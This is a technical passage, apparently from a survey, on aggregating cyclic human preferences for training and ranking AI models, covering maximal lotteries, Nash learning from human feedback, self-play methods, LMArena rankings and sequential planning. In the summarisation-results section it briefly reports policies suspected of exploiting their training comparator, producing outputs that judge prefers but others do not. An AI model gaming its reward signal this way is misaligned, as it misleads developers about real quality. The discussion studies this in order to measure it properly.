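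The evidence that Condorcet winners are common comes mostly from political elections, which have few candidates. In one simulation with 15 voters, the chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty. A language model has far more possible responses, and Zhang and colleagues often found none that beat all the others. Here it is more useful to read the probabilities as shares. If a thousand people ask the same question, about 500 get response A, 333 get B and 167 get C. But each person gets only one answer, and someone who asks twice may get two different ones. The designer could draw once and always give the result, but this gives up the guarantee, because the draw could be C when nine of the twelve annotators prefer B to C.

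*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids randomisation by changing the game. A leader chooses an option first, and a follower sees it and chooses the best reply. Because the follower sees the choice, the leader has no reason to randomise and can pick the option with the best worst case. For the annotators this is B, which wins at least 5/12 of the time. The follower replies to B with A, to A with C and to C with B.

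The follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. The leader and follower offer B, then A, then C. A randomly drawn annotator gets their favourite within two attempts 75% of the time, against 56% with two draws from the maximal lottery. The lottery's figure rises to 69% if it never repeats an answer the user has rejected, which removes most of the follower's advantage. Pásztor and colleagues also trained a small language model to play both roles, and a preference model ranked the follower's revision above the leader's first answer in about 60% of comparisons.

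Unlike the maximal lottery, the leader's rule can pick an option that loses to every other option. Suppose three options beat one another in a circle, each by 80% to 20%, and a fourth loses to all of them by 55% to 45%. The leader picks the fourth because its worst result is 45%, while the worst result for each of the others is 20%. The maximal lottery divides all its probability among the first three.

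Another complaint is that pairwise rules give a mild preference as much weight as a strong one. A majority rule therefore makes the admissions chatbot leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users would slightly rather not read about it. Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, this objection is weaker, because people with little at stake choose less reliably. If we scale the largest gain to 1 and set β to 5, users in the majority choose to omit the grant only 51% of the time, while those in the minority choose to include it 99% of the time. Mentioning the grant then wins 59% of comparisons, but only because the majority's choices are noisy. If users always noticed and reported small differences, 80% would again choose to leave it out.

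Designers can also lose information about strength by recording only which response won each contest. The annotators' lottery then becomes 1/3 for each response. Christiano was content with such data for most purposes, but here using it moves a sixth of the probability from A to C, the response with the worst defeat.

Maximal lotteries can also respond to new evidence in a way that is hard to defend to a stakeholder. Suppose different annotators judge each pair, and a fresh group prefers B to C by ten to two instead of nine to three. Although B has improved and nothing else has changed, B's probability falls from 33% to 29%, while A's rises from 50% to 57%. This happens because a weaker C is less of a threat to A, which makes A safer to name. The rule is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants an option's probability to rise whenever people like it more.

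### Ranking AI models

Developers and researchers also use these rules to compare whole AI systems. On public leaderboards such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users see answers from two anonymous models and say which is better. Each model then gets a Bradley–Terry score fitted to these judgments. The scores therefore share the Borda rule's faults, including its sensitivity to near-copies, which matters when companies release several versions of the same model. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B instead of one, Elo ratings predict that A beats C only 63% of the time.

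Gölz and colleagues point out that their welfare bounds also apply here, so the top model on such a leaderboard could be much worse for the average user than another model on the list. They are particularly concerned about which pairs users see. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and some ways of selecting pairs put no upper limit on the loss of welfare.

A maximal lottery over models produces a set of winners instead of a ranking. To get a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues find the maximal lottery, put every model with a positive probability in the top tier, remove those models, and repeat with the rest to form the lower tiers. This method ranks the five people's colours blue, red, green. It puts all three of the annotators' responses in the top tier, which accurately describes a cycle but doesn't pick a single winner.

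Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that a small change in who votes can greatly change the result. In their example, two groups of users compare three models, and every contest within a group ends 80% to 20%. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats both of the others and Model 2 beats Model 3. Among Spanish speakers, Model 1 beats Model 2, Model 2 beats Model 3, and Model 3 beats Model 1. If 51% of the users are Spanish speakers, the combined majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives Models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and Model 2 the remaining 1%. If 49% are, Model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability.

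The guarantee changes smoothly even when the lottery jumps. If the designer keeps the first lottery after the shift, its worst win probability is still 49.4%. In general, a fixed lottery's worst expected margin cannot change by more than the largest change in any single margin. The jump therefore matters little if the only concern is how often the choice wins, but it still matters to the developer of Model 3, whose chance of being chosen depends on the lottery.

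A designer who needs the probabilities to be stable can add a penalty for uneven lotteries. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty in a method that learns a separate lottery for each prompt, task or user group. With a penalty of (λ/2) Σ p(a)², there is exactly one equilibrium, and it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the margins. But the penalised lottery is no longer guaranteed to choose a Condorcet winner. If one of two options wins 55% of the time, the maximal lottery always chooses it, whereas the penalised lottery with λ = 0.2 chooses it only 75% of the time.

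Khalaf and colleagues address a different problem, that a lottery that does well overall may do badly in one group. In their example, always choosing Model 1 is ideal for English speakers, but among Spanish speakers it wins only 20% of the time against Model 3. Their robust lottery maximises the worst win probability over all opponents and a range of possible mixes of the groups, and it can still be found with a linear program. If any mix is possible, the lottery picks Model 1 with probability 2/3 and Model 2 with probability 1/3, and it wins at least 40% of the time in either language. It includes Model 2, which loses to Model 1 in both languages, because Model 2 does better than Model 1 against Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

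They then applied both methods to real LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery for the combined votes put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top. The robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about the winner between 42% and 47% of the time.

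All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones now rank above them, but the choice between the two methods remains. Someone who must pick one model for a typical user can rely on the pooled winner. A company that serves many language groups and can send different requests to different models gains more by looking at each group's table separately before combining them.

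## Training a policy on comparisons

The linear program for a maximal lottery needs the margin of every pair, but a language model can produce far more responses to a prompt than anyone could list. Since the model already chooses its responses at random, a developer can train it to act as the lottery. The training requires a comparator, which is a model that predicts the verdict on any two responses, and an update rule that moves the policy towards the equilibrium.

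### The comparator

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a language model on 92,820 comparisons to judge which of two summaries is better. The prompt contains the original text, both summaries and a request to say which is better, and the model outputs the probability that one summary beats the other. It agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size trained on the same data.

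This gain is small and does not necessarily come from cycles. A model given both summaries can also compare them directly and detect, for example, that only one mentions the main point.

A comparator is less sensitive than a reward model to which pairs annotators compare. When the twelve annotators did not compare B with C, the fitted reward for B fell from first place to last. A flexible comparator would still learn the right win probabilities for the other two pairs, but its prediction for the missing pair would be a guess.

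Like a human rater, a comparator that reads two responses together may favour whichever comes first, and averaging over both orders doubles its cost. An alternative is to build the change of sign into the formula. If each response a has two features, a₁ and a₂, then

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ - a₂b₁

changes sign when a and b swap places, and it can represent a cycle. With A = (1, 0), B = (-1, 1/6) and C = (-1, -1/3), it gives exactly the annotators' margins of 1/6 for A over B, 1/2 for B over C and 1/3 for C over A. Scalar reward is a special case. If every response has the features (r, 1), where r is its reward, then s(a, b) = r(a) - r(b).

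Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study the general version in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. They multiply the feature vectors of the two responses by a skew-symmetric matrix, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped, and convert the result to a win probability. A matrix of rank 2r can hold r terms like the one above. One term is enough for any three responses, but n responses may need up to n/2 terms, so a low rank limits which cycles the model can represent.

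The following table shows the cost of evaluating every pair among eight responses to one prompt.

| Evaluation | Runs of the large model | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 8 | No |
| Joint comparator, one order | 28 | Yes |
| Joint comparator, both orders | 56 | Yes |
| Low-rank comparator | 8, plus 28 short sums | Yes, up to its rank |

Each run of the joint comparator also reads two responses instead of one.

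### A reward that moves with the policy

The simplest way to train on comparisons is to reward a response for beating the policy's other responses. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Compare each response with the others.
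3. Reward each response with the share of the others that it beats.
4. Use these rewards for a small step of ordinary reinforcement learning.

At any moment, the reward is a scalar, so standard training algorithms can use it without modification, but it changes as the policy changes. The next table shows the annotators' three responses under different policies. A comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win.

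| Policy's shares of A, B and C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 50%, 33%, 17% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has the highest reward first, then A, then C, then B again. At the maximal lottery, in the last row, all three rewards are equal, so shifting probability among the responses would not raise the expected reward. If the win probabilities followed a Bradley–Terry model, the rewards would still change, but their order would stay the same, because a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent.

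### Why self-play circles

If a policy starts from equal shares and always switches entirely to the response with the highest reward, it cycles through B, A, C forever.

Smaller steps do not solve this problem. Let each round multiply the probability of response y by e^(ηw(y)), where w(y) is its win rate against the current policy π and η is the step size, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The maximal lottery p* wins exactly half the time against any mixture of the three responses. With this fact, a short calculation shows that the KL distance from p* to the policy changes in each round by

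log Σ π(y) e^(η(w(y) - ½)).

A policy ties with itself, so the average of w(y) - ½ under π is zero. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the expression cannot be negative. Therefore, unless the policy started at the equilibrium, it moves away from it in every round and spirals outwards.

The average of the policies over all rounds behaves much better. Regret is how much the best fixed response, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the learner. A learner that plays against itself always has a margin of zero, so its regret is the total margin of the best fixed response against all its past policies. Dividing by the number of rounds gives the margin of that response against the average policy. This margin goes to zero if the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for multiplicative updates with suitable step sizes. Swamy and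 colleagues use this argument to prove that a single policy playing against itself is enough, which avoids the extra computation and instability of training two opponents.

Averaging fails if the regret is large. For example, the average of the endlessly repeating sequence B, A, C is one-third each, and B beats that mixture by a margin of 1/9. Averaging also takes a lot of storage or compute for language models, because the developer must store every past policy or train a new one to imitate the mixture.

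A KL penalty can make the latest policy converge without averaging. In the following table, each round replaces the policy with the best reply to the previous one, subject to a penalty of size β for moving away from equal shares of A, B and C. The entries are the percentages of each.

| Round | No penalty | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 100, 0 | 14, 73, 14 | 23, 53, 23 |
| 2 | 100, 0, 0 | 57, 42, 1 | 36, 50, 13 |
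| 3 | 0, 0, 100 | 62, 13, 25 | 44, 37, 19 |
| 4 | 0, 100, 0 | 9, 22, 69 | 34, 38, 28 |
| 5 | 100, 0, 0 | 1, 98, 2 | 28, 50, 22 |
| Equilibrium | 50, 33, 17 | 41, 42, 17 | 35, 44, 21 |

With β = 0.1 the policy slowly converges in a spiral, while with β = 0.05 it keeps circling. If each round moves the log-probabilities only a quarter of the way to the new reply, the policy settles even with the smaller penalty, at 41%, 42% and 17%.

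The penalty changes the equilibrium as well as the path to it. Adding the penalty with β = 0.1 changes the most common response from A to B, the winner under the Borda rule. The policy's guaranteed minimum win rate against any response falls only slightly, from 50% to 47.7%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* builds the penalty into the game. Two policies compete, and the first receives

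P(π beats π') - β KL(π || π_ref) + β KL(π' || π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. Each player wants to win without moving far from the reference. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first version of this approach, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution with what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options but do not always choose the best.

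At the equilibrium, both policies make π(y) proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. This is the RLHF formula with the win rate in place of the reward. The difference is that π appears on both sides, so a developer cannot calculate the policy directly and has to approach it in rounds. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, does this in three steps:

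1. Mix the current policy with the reference by making the opponent's probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1-ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find the win rate of each response against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probabilities by e^(η × win rate) and rescale them to get the new policy.

Suppose β = 0.1, η = 1, and the policy produces A, B and C 10%, 80% and 10% of the time. If the reference policy produces each equally often, the opponent produces them 12%, 76% and 12% of the time. Their win rates against this opponent are 0.54, 0.52 and 0.33, and the new policy produces them 12%, 78% and 10% of the time.

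With step sizes that shrink over time, the KL distance from the equilibrium to the latest policy after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so the policies don't need to be averaged. Munos and colleagues compare this with a related update that plays against the unmixed policy. That update also converges, but its guaranteed speed depends on the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, which is tiny for long texts.

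The bound is not very informative about real training, however. The experiments in the paper used β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, for which the formula gives a KL distance of 12.5. At that distance, the two policies' probabilities can differ by a typical factor of more than 200,000. The proof also depends on the developer being able to adjust the probability of each response separately.

In practice, the developer samples one response from the policy and one from the mixed opponent, then uses the comparator to estimate the probability that the first response wins. Training makes the first response more likely if this probability, minus the KL penalty, is above one half. Sampling whole responses from the exact mixture takes too much computation, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' scores for each next token. They acknowledge that this gives a different distribution but do not analyse the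 difference. The weight on the reference model is a separate setting here, ranging from 0 for plain self-play to 1 for training against the fixed reference model.

### Who judged the summaries

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation, against a baseline of RLHF with a scalar reward model. All the policies started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate good summaries. They compared the finished policies under two judges. One was the comparator used in training, with the KL penalties included in the score, and the other was PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model not used in training. The table shows how each policy did against the baseline.

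| Weight on the reference in the opponent | Training comparator, with penalties | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 0.741 | 0.489 |
| 0.125 | 0.769 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| 0.375 | 0.744 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.501 |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 0.167 | 0.148 |

Self-play appears to beat RLHF easily when judged by the comparator used in self-play training, but PaLM 2 rates the two about equal. Differences in the penalties used to train the two policies explain some of this discrepancy. Still, a policy can learn to produce outputs that its training comparator prefers but other judges don't, so a gain measured by that comparator is weak evidence of improvement.

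In the PaLM 2 results, Nash-MD does best with a small weight on the reference, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.023. But the figures for neighbouring weights fall from 0.598 to 0.519 and then rise to 0.561, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are as large as some of the gains. Choosing the best of several settings also overstates how well that setting performs. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that one method is better, partly because the reward model and the comparator may differ in quality.

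The policy trained against the fixed reference did worst of the trained policies in the table, although it beat the reference model 94% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited the comparator by adapting too closely to one opponent. It may also have had little left to learn from an opponent it already beat in nearly every comparison. RLHF was a strong baseline, beating the same reference model 99% of the time.

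No humans judged the finished summaries. The experiment did not measure how often the preferences were cyclic, so it cannot show whether the gains came from handling cycles or from changing the opponent.

### Control tasks with a known answer

Swamy and colleagues programmed the preferences, so they did not have to choose a judge. They compared SPO with a scalar reward model that they kept updating during training, which is a stronger baseline than a reward model trained once. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

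In the first test, three groups each ranked three options transitively, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the maximal lottery almost exactly across different group sizes, while the policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A final position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, the position further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium covers all directions evenly. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, so it matched the equilibrium on average. But a policy that kept cycling without settling would produce the same pattern, and a developer who stopped training at any given point would have had a robot that favoured one direction. The theorem applies to the average policy, but the practical version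 of SPO returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

The other tests had no cycles among groups. When the preferred trajectory was the one with the higher programmed reward, SPO matched or improved on the reward model, although this setting should suit a reward model best. When the researchers reversed some verdicts at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, which SPO does not do. SPO did better than the reward model when the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the episode below a limit.

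These results are precise because the preferences were programmed, but they provide no evidence about what people would prefer. The three-option test shows directly that the method can find an equilibrium that a scalar reward cannot represent.

### Several opponents

More recent methods mostly try to make self-play steadier. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against several of its own past versions at once. They argue that training against a single opponent causes oscillation because the policy keeps adapting to one distribution of responses. The update uses the average win rate against all opponents, which equals the win rate against one opponent that picks a past version at random. So although they describe the method as a game with many players, adding players has a similar effect to averaging.

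Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model with nine billion parameters, for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. INPO, the closest competitor, is a self-play method that uses only the latest policy and the reference policy.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
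| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| Several past opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

The judge was independent of the training signal, which makes these gains more convincing than if the comparator used in training had also scored the policy. However, the gains can't be evidence that the method handles cycles, because the training preferences came from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, and so contained no cycles. A steadier update is a more likely explanation for the gains. Wu and colleagues also highlight a score of 3.33% on a 2024 mathematics competition, where the other methods in the table scored zero, but the competition has 30 problems, so the difference is one correct answer. They tried a version in which each player has its own reward model, but the convergence guarantee does not extend to it.

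### Smaller steps and repeated revision

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply self-play to models that generate images. They explain that replacing the policy with its best reply is unstable, as in the annotators' example, and they add a second penalty, for moving away from the previous policy, to keep the steps small. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy discourages the model from exploiting the comparator.

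Hu and colleagues' method only partly avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, contrary to their claim. Their loss is the logistic loss on the difference between two implied rewards, so each round in effect fits a Bradley–Terry model to samples from the previous policy. Such a fit follows the Borda score, which here is roughly SPO's moving reward. Repeated fits can therefore follow a cycle, even though no single fit can represent one. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect a reward model to approximate their method on average if the developer updates the model often enough on fresh samples.

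Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with repeated revision. Given a response x, their method draws the next response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. It then revises y in the same way. Suppose U(x, y) is the probability that the annotators prefer y to x, minus one half, divided by β = 0.1. Revising A then gives C 79% of the time, revising B gives A 68% of the time, and revising C gives B 91% of the time. In the long run, the process produces A 32% of the time, B 40% and C 28%. The Nash equilibrium with the same penalty is 35% A, 44% B and 21% C.

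This process always converges, and the distance to its limit shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. The factor depends on how far U is from additive, and Koriyama and Liang bound that distance using the largest sum around any loop of three responses. They prove a similar result for a version of Nash learning, and it improves on Nash-MD's 1/T rate if the developer chooses the right step size. If every loop sum is zero, revision and Nash learning both give the policy that RLHF would produce using the average preference for each response as its reward.

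When loop sums are small, two rounds of penalised self-play may be enough, because the first is already RLHF on average preferences and the second adds the main correction for cycles. The annotators' preferences are too cyclic for two rounds to be enough. With β = 0.1, the share of A is still 36% after two rounds and rises to 44% after three, before falling again.

The revision method needs a model that can read a response and write one that is preferred to it, but the developer trains this model only once and can let users ask for revisions until they are satisfied. In an evenly balanced three-way cycle, a user who wants one particular response needs three independent draws on average, but only two if each new response is the best reply to the previous one. Koriyama and Liang report only one experiment comparing the resulting policies, a simulation with 20 options, so it is unclear how well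 the method would work for a language model.

### Cost and stability

Training with a scalar reward can use one response per prompt and one run of the reward model. SPO needs at least two responses per prompt. In tasks without prompts, it can reuse a queue of 10 to 100 earlier samples, but for a language model the samples must answer the same prompt. Many developers who train on a scalar reward already sample several responses per prompt to reduce noise, so for them the comparisons are the main extra work. Nash-MD must also run both the policy and the reference model for every token of the opponent's response.

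Noise matters more for a moving reward. If the comparator reports only the winner, the win rate of an evenly matched response against seven others has a standard error of √(0.25/7), or about 0.19. Under equal shares, the annotators' responses have win rates of 0.47, 0.56 and 0.47, so the error is about twice the 0.09 difference that the policy has to learn from. Without a penalty, the problem gets worse near an equilibrium, because the win rates of all the responses in use approach one half. A comparator that reports probabilities reduces the noise, but the choice of opponents still adds some.

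Errors in the comparator are less damaging if the game includes a penalty. Lee and colleagues prove that if a developer finds the equilibrium for an estimated comparator, the advantage an opponent can gain under the true preferences grows at most with the square of the estimation error. Halving a small error therefore reduces the bound to a quarter. Without the penalty, their bound falls only in proportion to the error. The squared bound holds for a broad class of penalties, not just KL.

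A comparator can save work when training continues over many rounds. Munos and colleagues point out that the developer has to refit a reward model as the policy changes, but can keep a trained comparator and train it further on new comparisons. This advantage is smaller in practice, because a comparator trained on old responses may still judge new ones badly.

These experiments are also small by current standards. None of their policies has more than nine billion parameters, while Wu and colleagues name Claude and Gemini among the systems built with the Bradley–Terry approach. A developer considering a switch to a comparator can first sample several responses per prompt from the current policy, have people compare every pair, and measure the loop sums. If the sums are close to what noise would produce, a comparator will probably lead to much the same policy as a scalar reward and cost more.

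## Choosing over many steps

A language model that answers one prompt makes a single choice, but a robot makes thousands, and each one affects which choices come next. There are soon too many possible plans to compare them all. A scalar reward lets the agent avoid comparing every plan by solving the problem one state at a time.

### Working backwards

At the last decision, the agent takes the action with the highest reward, and that reward becomes the value of the state. One decision earlier, it adds each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the state that follows and again takes the highest total. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, describes this calculation:

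V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')],

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and the sum runs over all next states. Solving a problem this way is called dynamic programming. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to assign an action to every state. If the agent never returns to a state, one backward pass finds the best of them by evaluating 80 state–action pairs.

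The method relies on each state having its own value, which pairwise comparison does not provide. Suppose a language model first decides whether to give response A and, if not, chooses between B and C. With the rewards fitted to the twelve annotators' comparisons (0.34 for B and 0 for the others), the model would choose B at the second decision and therefore decline A at the first. It would also choose B if it considered the responses in another order.

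Working backwards with the annotators' majority verdicts gives a different answer for each order.

| Considered first | Later choice | First choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C, 9 to 3 | A over B, 7 to 5 | A |
| B | C over A, 8 to 4 | B over C, 9 to 3 | B |
| C | A over B, 7 to 5 | C over A, 8 to 4 | C |

The response that the model considers first always wins, even though every order offers the same three responses. To follow the maximal lottery in the first order, the model should give A with probability 1/2 and otherwise choose B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. A backward pass would never choose C at the second decision, because B beats it nine to three. But C is useful because a rival might still choose A, which C beats, even though the model has already declined A.

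The value of the second decision therefore depends on the rival. If the rival always gives A, the decision is worth a margin of 1/3, and the model should choose C. If the rival always gives C, it is worth 1/2, and the model should choose B.

### Rankings that cannot be solved backwards

Working backwards can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) turns Allais's gambles into a two-step problem. The 75% chance of getting nothing comes first, and anyone who gets past it chooses between the guaranteed $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. Many people would take the guaranteed money at that point but prefer the gamble when they plan from the start. These preferences can be transitive, and Gilbert and Spanjaard reproduce them with a score for each lottery. But the preferences violate independence,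 so the best plan from the start includes a choice that the person would reject when they reached it.

In decision theory, a sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, so it takes the $3,000. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. Gilbert and Spanjaard study resolute choice, partly because a sophisticated chooser who violates independence can end up with a plan that is worse on any reasonable view of money. Resolute choice suits machines better than people because a designer can fix a machine's policy in advance. However, the agent will sometimes take an action that its preferences rank lower at that moment.

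For resolute agents with general pairwise preferences, Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that finding the deterministic plan with the smallest worst defeat is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large problems. If the agent may randomise, a linear program solves the problem in polynomial time.

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) asked which preferences allow an agent to work backwards. They call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any history that can occur, and they prove that a complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

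Their counterexample is equivalent to a game in which an agent decides whether to press a button, a coin is tossed, and the agent decides again. The designer ranks lotteries over histories by their expected number of presses. More presses are better if every history in the lottery starts with no press followed by heads, and fewer are better otherwise. Before the toss, tails is still possible, so the best plan is never to press. If the agent has not pressed and the coin lands heads, every remaining history meets the condition for more presses to be better, so pressing is now best and no policy is best both before and after the toss.

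The result depends on requiring a policy to be best at every point. A resolute agent in the button game has a good plan, which is never to press.

Colaço Carr and colleagues add a condition called consistency to guarantee an optimal policy. If lottery B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. This is slightly weaker than independence, because a strict preference may become a tie after mixing. If the ranking is complete, transitive and consistent, and the number of steps is finite, then some deterministic policy is optimal, and the agent can find it by working backwards from the last step. At each history, it chooses the action that leads to the best lottery, given the best choices it has already found for later steps. The Bellman equation is the special case in which the ranking comes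 from a reward.

The theorem also covers some goals that no reward can express. For example, a courier firm might want as many deliveries as possible and break ties by choosing fewer complaints. This ranking violates continuity but is consistent, so the firm's van can still plan backwards. The theorem does not cover the annotators' preferences, because they are not transitive.

### Planning against a fixed rival

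An agent with cyclic preferences can still use the Bellman equation if it holds the rival fixed. In 2015, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, applied Fishburn's function φ to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They compare policies by the outcomes in which they end. If a rival reaches outcome f' with probability q(f'), then reaching f is worth

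R(f) = Σ q(f') φ(f, f').

This is an ordinary scalar reward that the agent receives at the end, so dynamic programming finds the best reply to the rival. The 2015 method starts with a few policies, finds the equilibrium among them, and adds the best reply to that equilibrium. It repeats these steps until no reply does better than the equilibrium. The final equilibrium may be a mixture of policies.

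This method requires a model of how actions change the state, and it has to store every policy in the mixture. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues removed both requirements in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (2016). Their agent records how often its past episodes ended in each outcome and treats this record as the rival. It learns the best reply with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. The record changes more slowly than these estimates, which gives the agent time to adapt. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the outcomes in the record approach those of an optimal policy.

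One experiment tested the agent on three dice that beat one another in a circle. Die A has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, die B has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, and die C has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. A beats B in 25 of the 36 possible rolls, B beats C in 21, and C beats A in 21. The agent first decided whether to roll A and, if not, chose between B and C. The best policy rolls A, B and C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. During training, the agent's frequencies moved around this point in shrinking triangles, slightly off centre because 10% of the episodes were random exploration. The cycle comes from comparing uncertain options by their chance of winning, and it occurs even though a higher number always beats a lower one.

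Another test with the same structure was a race in which a driver wanted to finish ahead of rivals but risked elimination by going too fast. Gilbert and colleagues compared their agent with three Q-learning agents that received a penalty for each unit of time and a larger one for elimination.

| Agent | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Loses to the pairwise agent | Beats the pairwise agent |
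|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 41% | 5.29 | | |
| Elimination penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Elimination penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Elimination penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The agent with a penalty of 10 nearly broke even, so a designer who guessed the right penalty would lose very little by using a scalar reward. The pairwise agent's advantage is that its designer didn't have to guess a penalty.

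### Markov decision contests

Both of these methods judge an episode by its outcome, which is awkward for an agent that runs indefinitely. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, compare individual moments instead. In their model, the Markov decision contest, M((s, a), (s', a')) is the margin by which taking action a in state s is better than taking a' in s'. Each policy has a long-run frequency x(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking a in s. A policy with frequencies x is optimal if

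Σ x(s, a) x'(s', a') M((s, a), (s', a')) ≥ 0

for the frequencies x' of every rival, where the sum runs over all pairs of moments. If M is a difference of rewards, this amounts to maximising the average reward per step.

For example, suppose A, B and C are activities of a household robot, and the annotators' margins apply to what it is doing at a random moment. A and B take one step each, and C takes two. The robot should spend 1/2 of its time on A, 1/3 on B and 1/6 on C, matching the probabilities in the maximal lottery. Because C lasts twice as long, the robot should pick A with probability 6/11, B with 4/11 and C with 1/11 each time it chooses an activity.

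Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never needs to remember the past. Some stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in a given state, does as well as any policy that uses the full history. The proof has two main steps. First, the criterion depends only on long-run frequencies, and these have to balance, so that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves:

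Σ x(s', a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s',

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all state–action pairs. Memory can change the order of events, but it cannot produce frequencies that violate this balance. And any frequencies that satisfy it can come from a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s. Second, the set of balanced frequencies is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every average of its members. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and some member is unbeaten.

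### Moments instead of trajectories

The contest draws one moment from each policy independently, so it doesn't account for how moments fit together. A robot that patrols the north and south corridors once each every night, as its owner wanted, spends half its patrols in each corridor. So does a robot that patrols north twice one night and south twice the next. If the state records only the current corridor, the two robots tie. Adding the first corridor patrolled that night to the state fixes this case, as it did for scalar reward. But if annotators can only judge whole trajectories, the designer still needs a way to turn their judgments into comparisons of moments.

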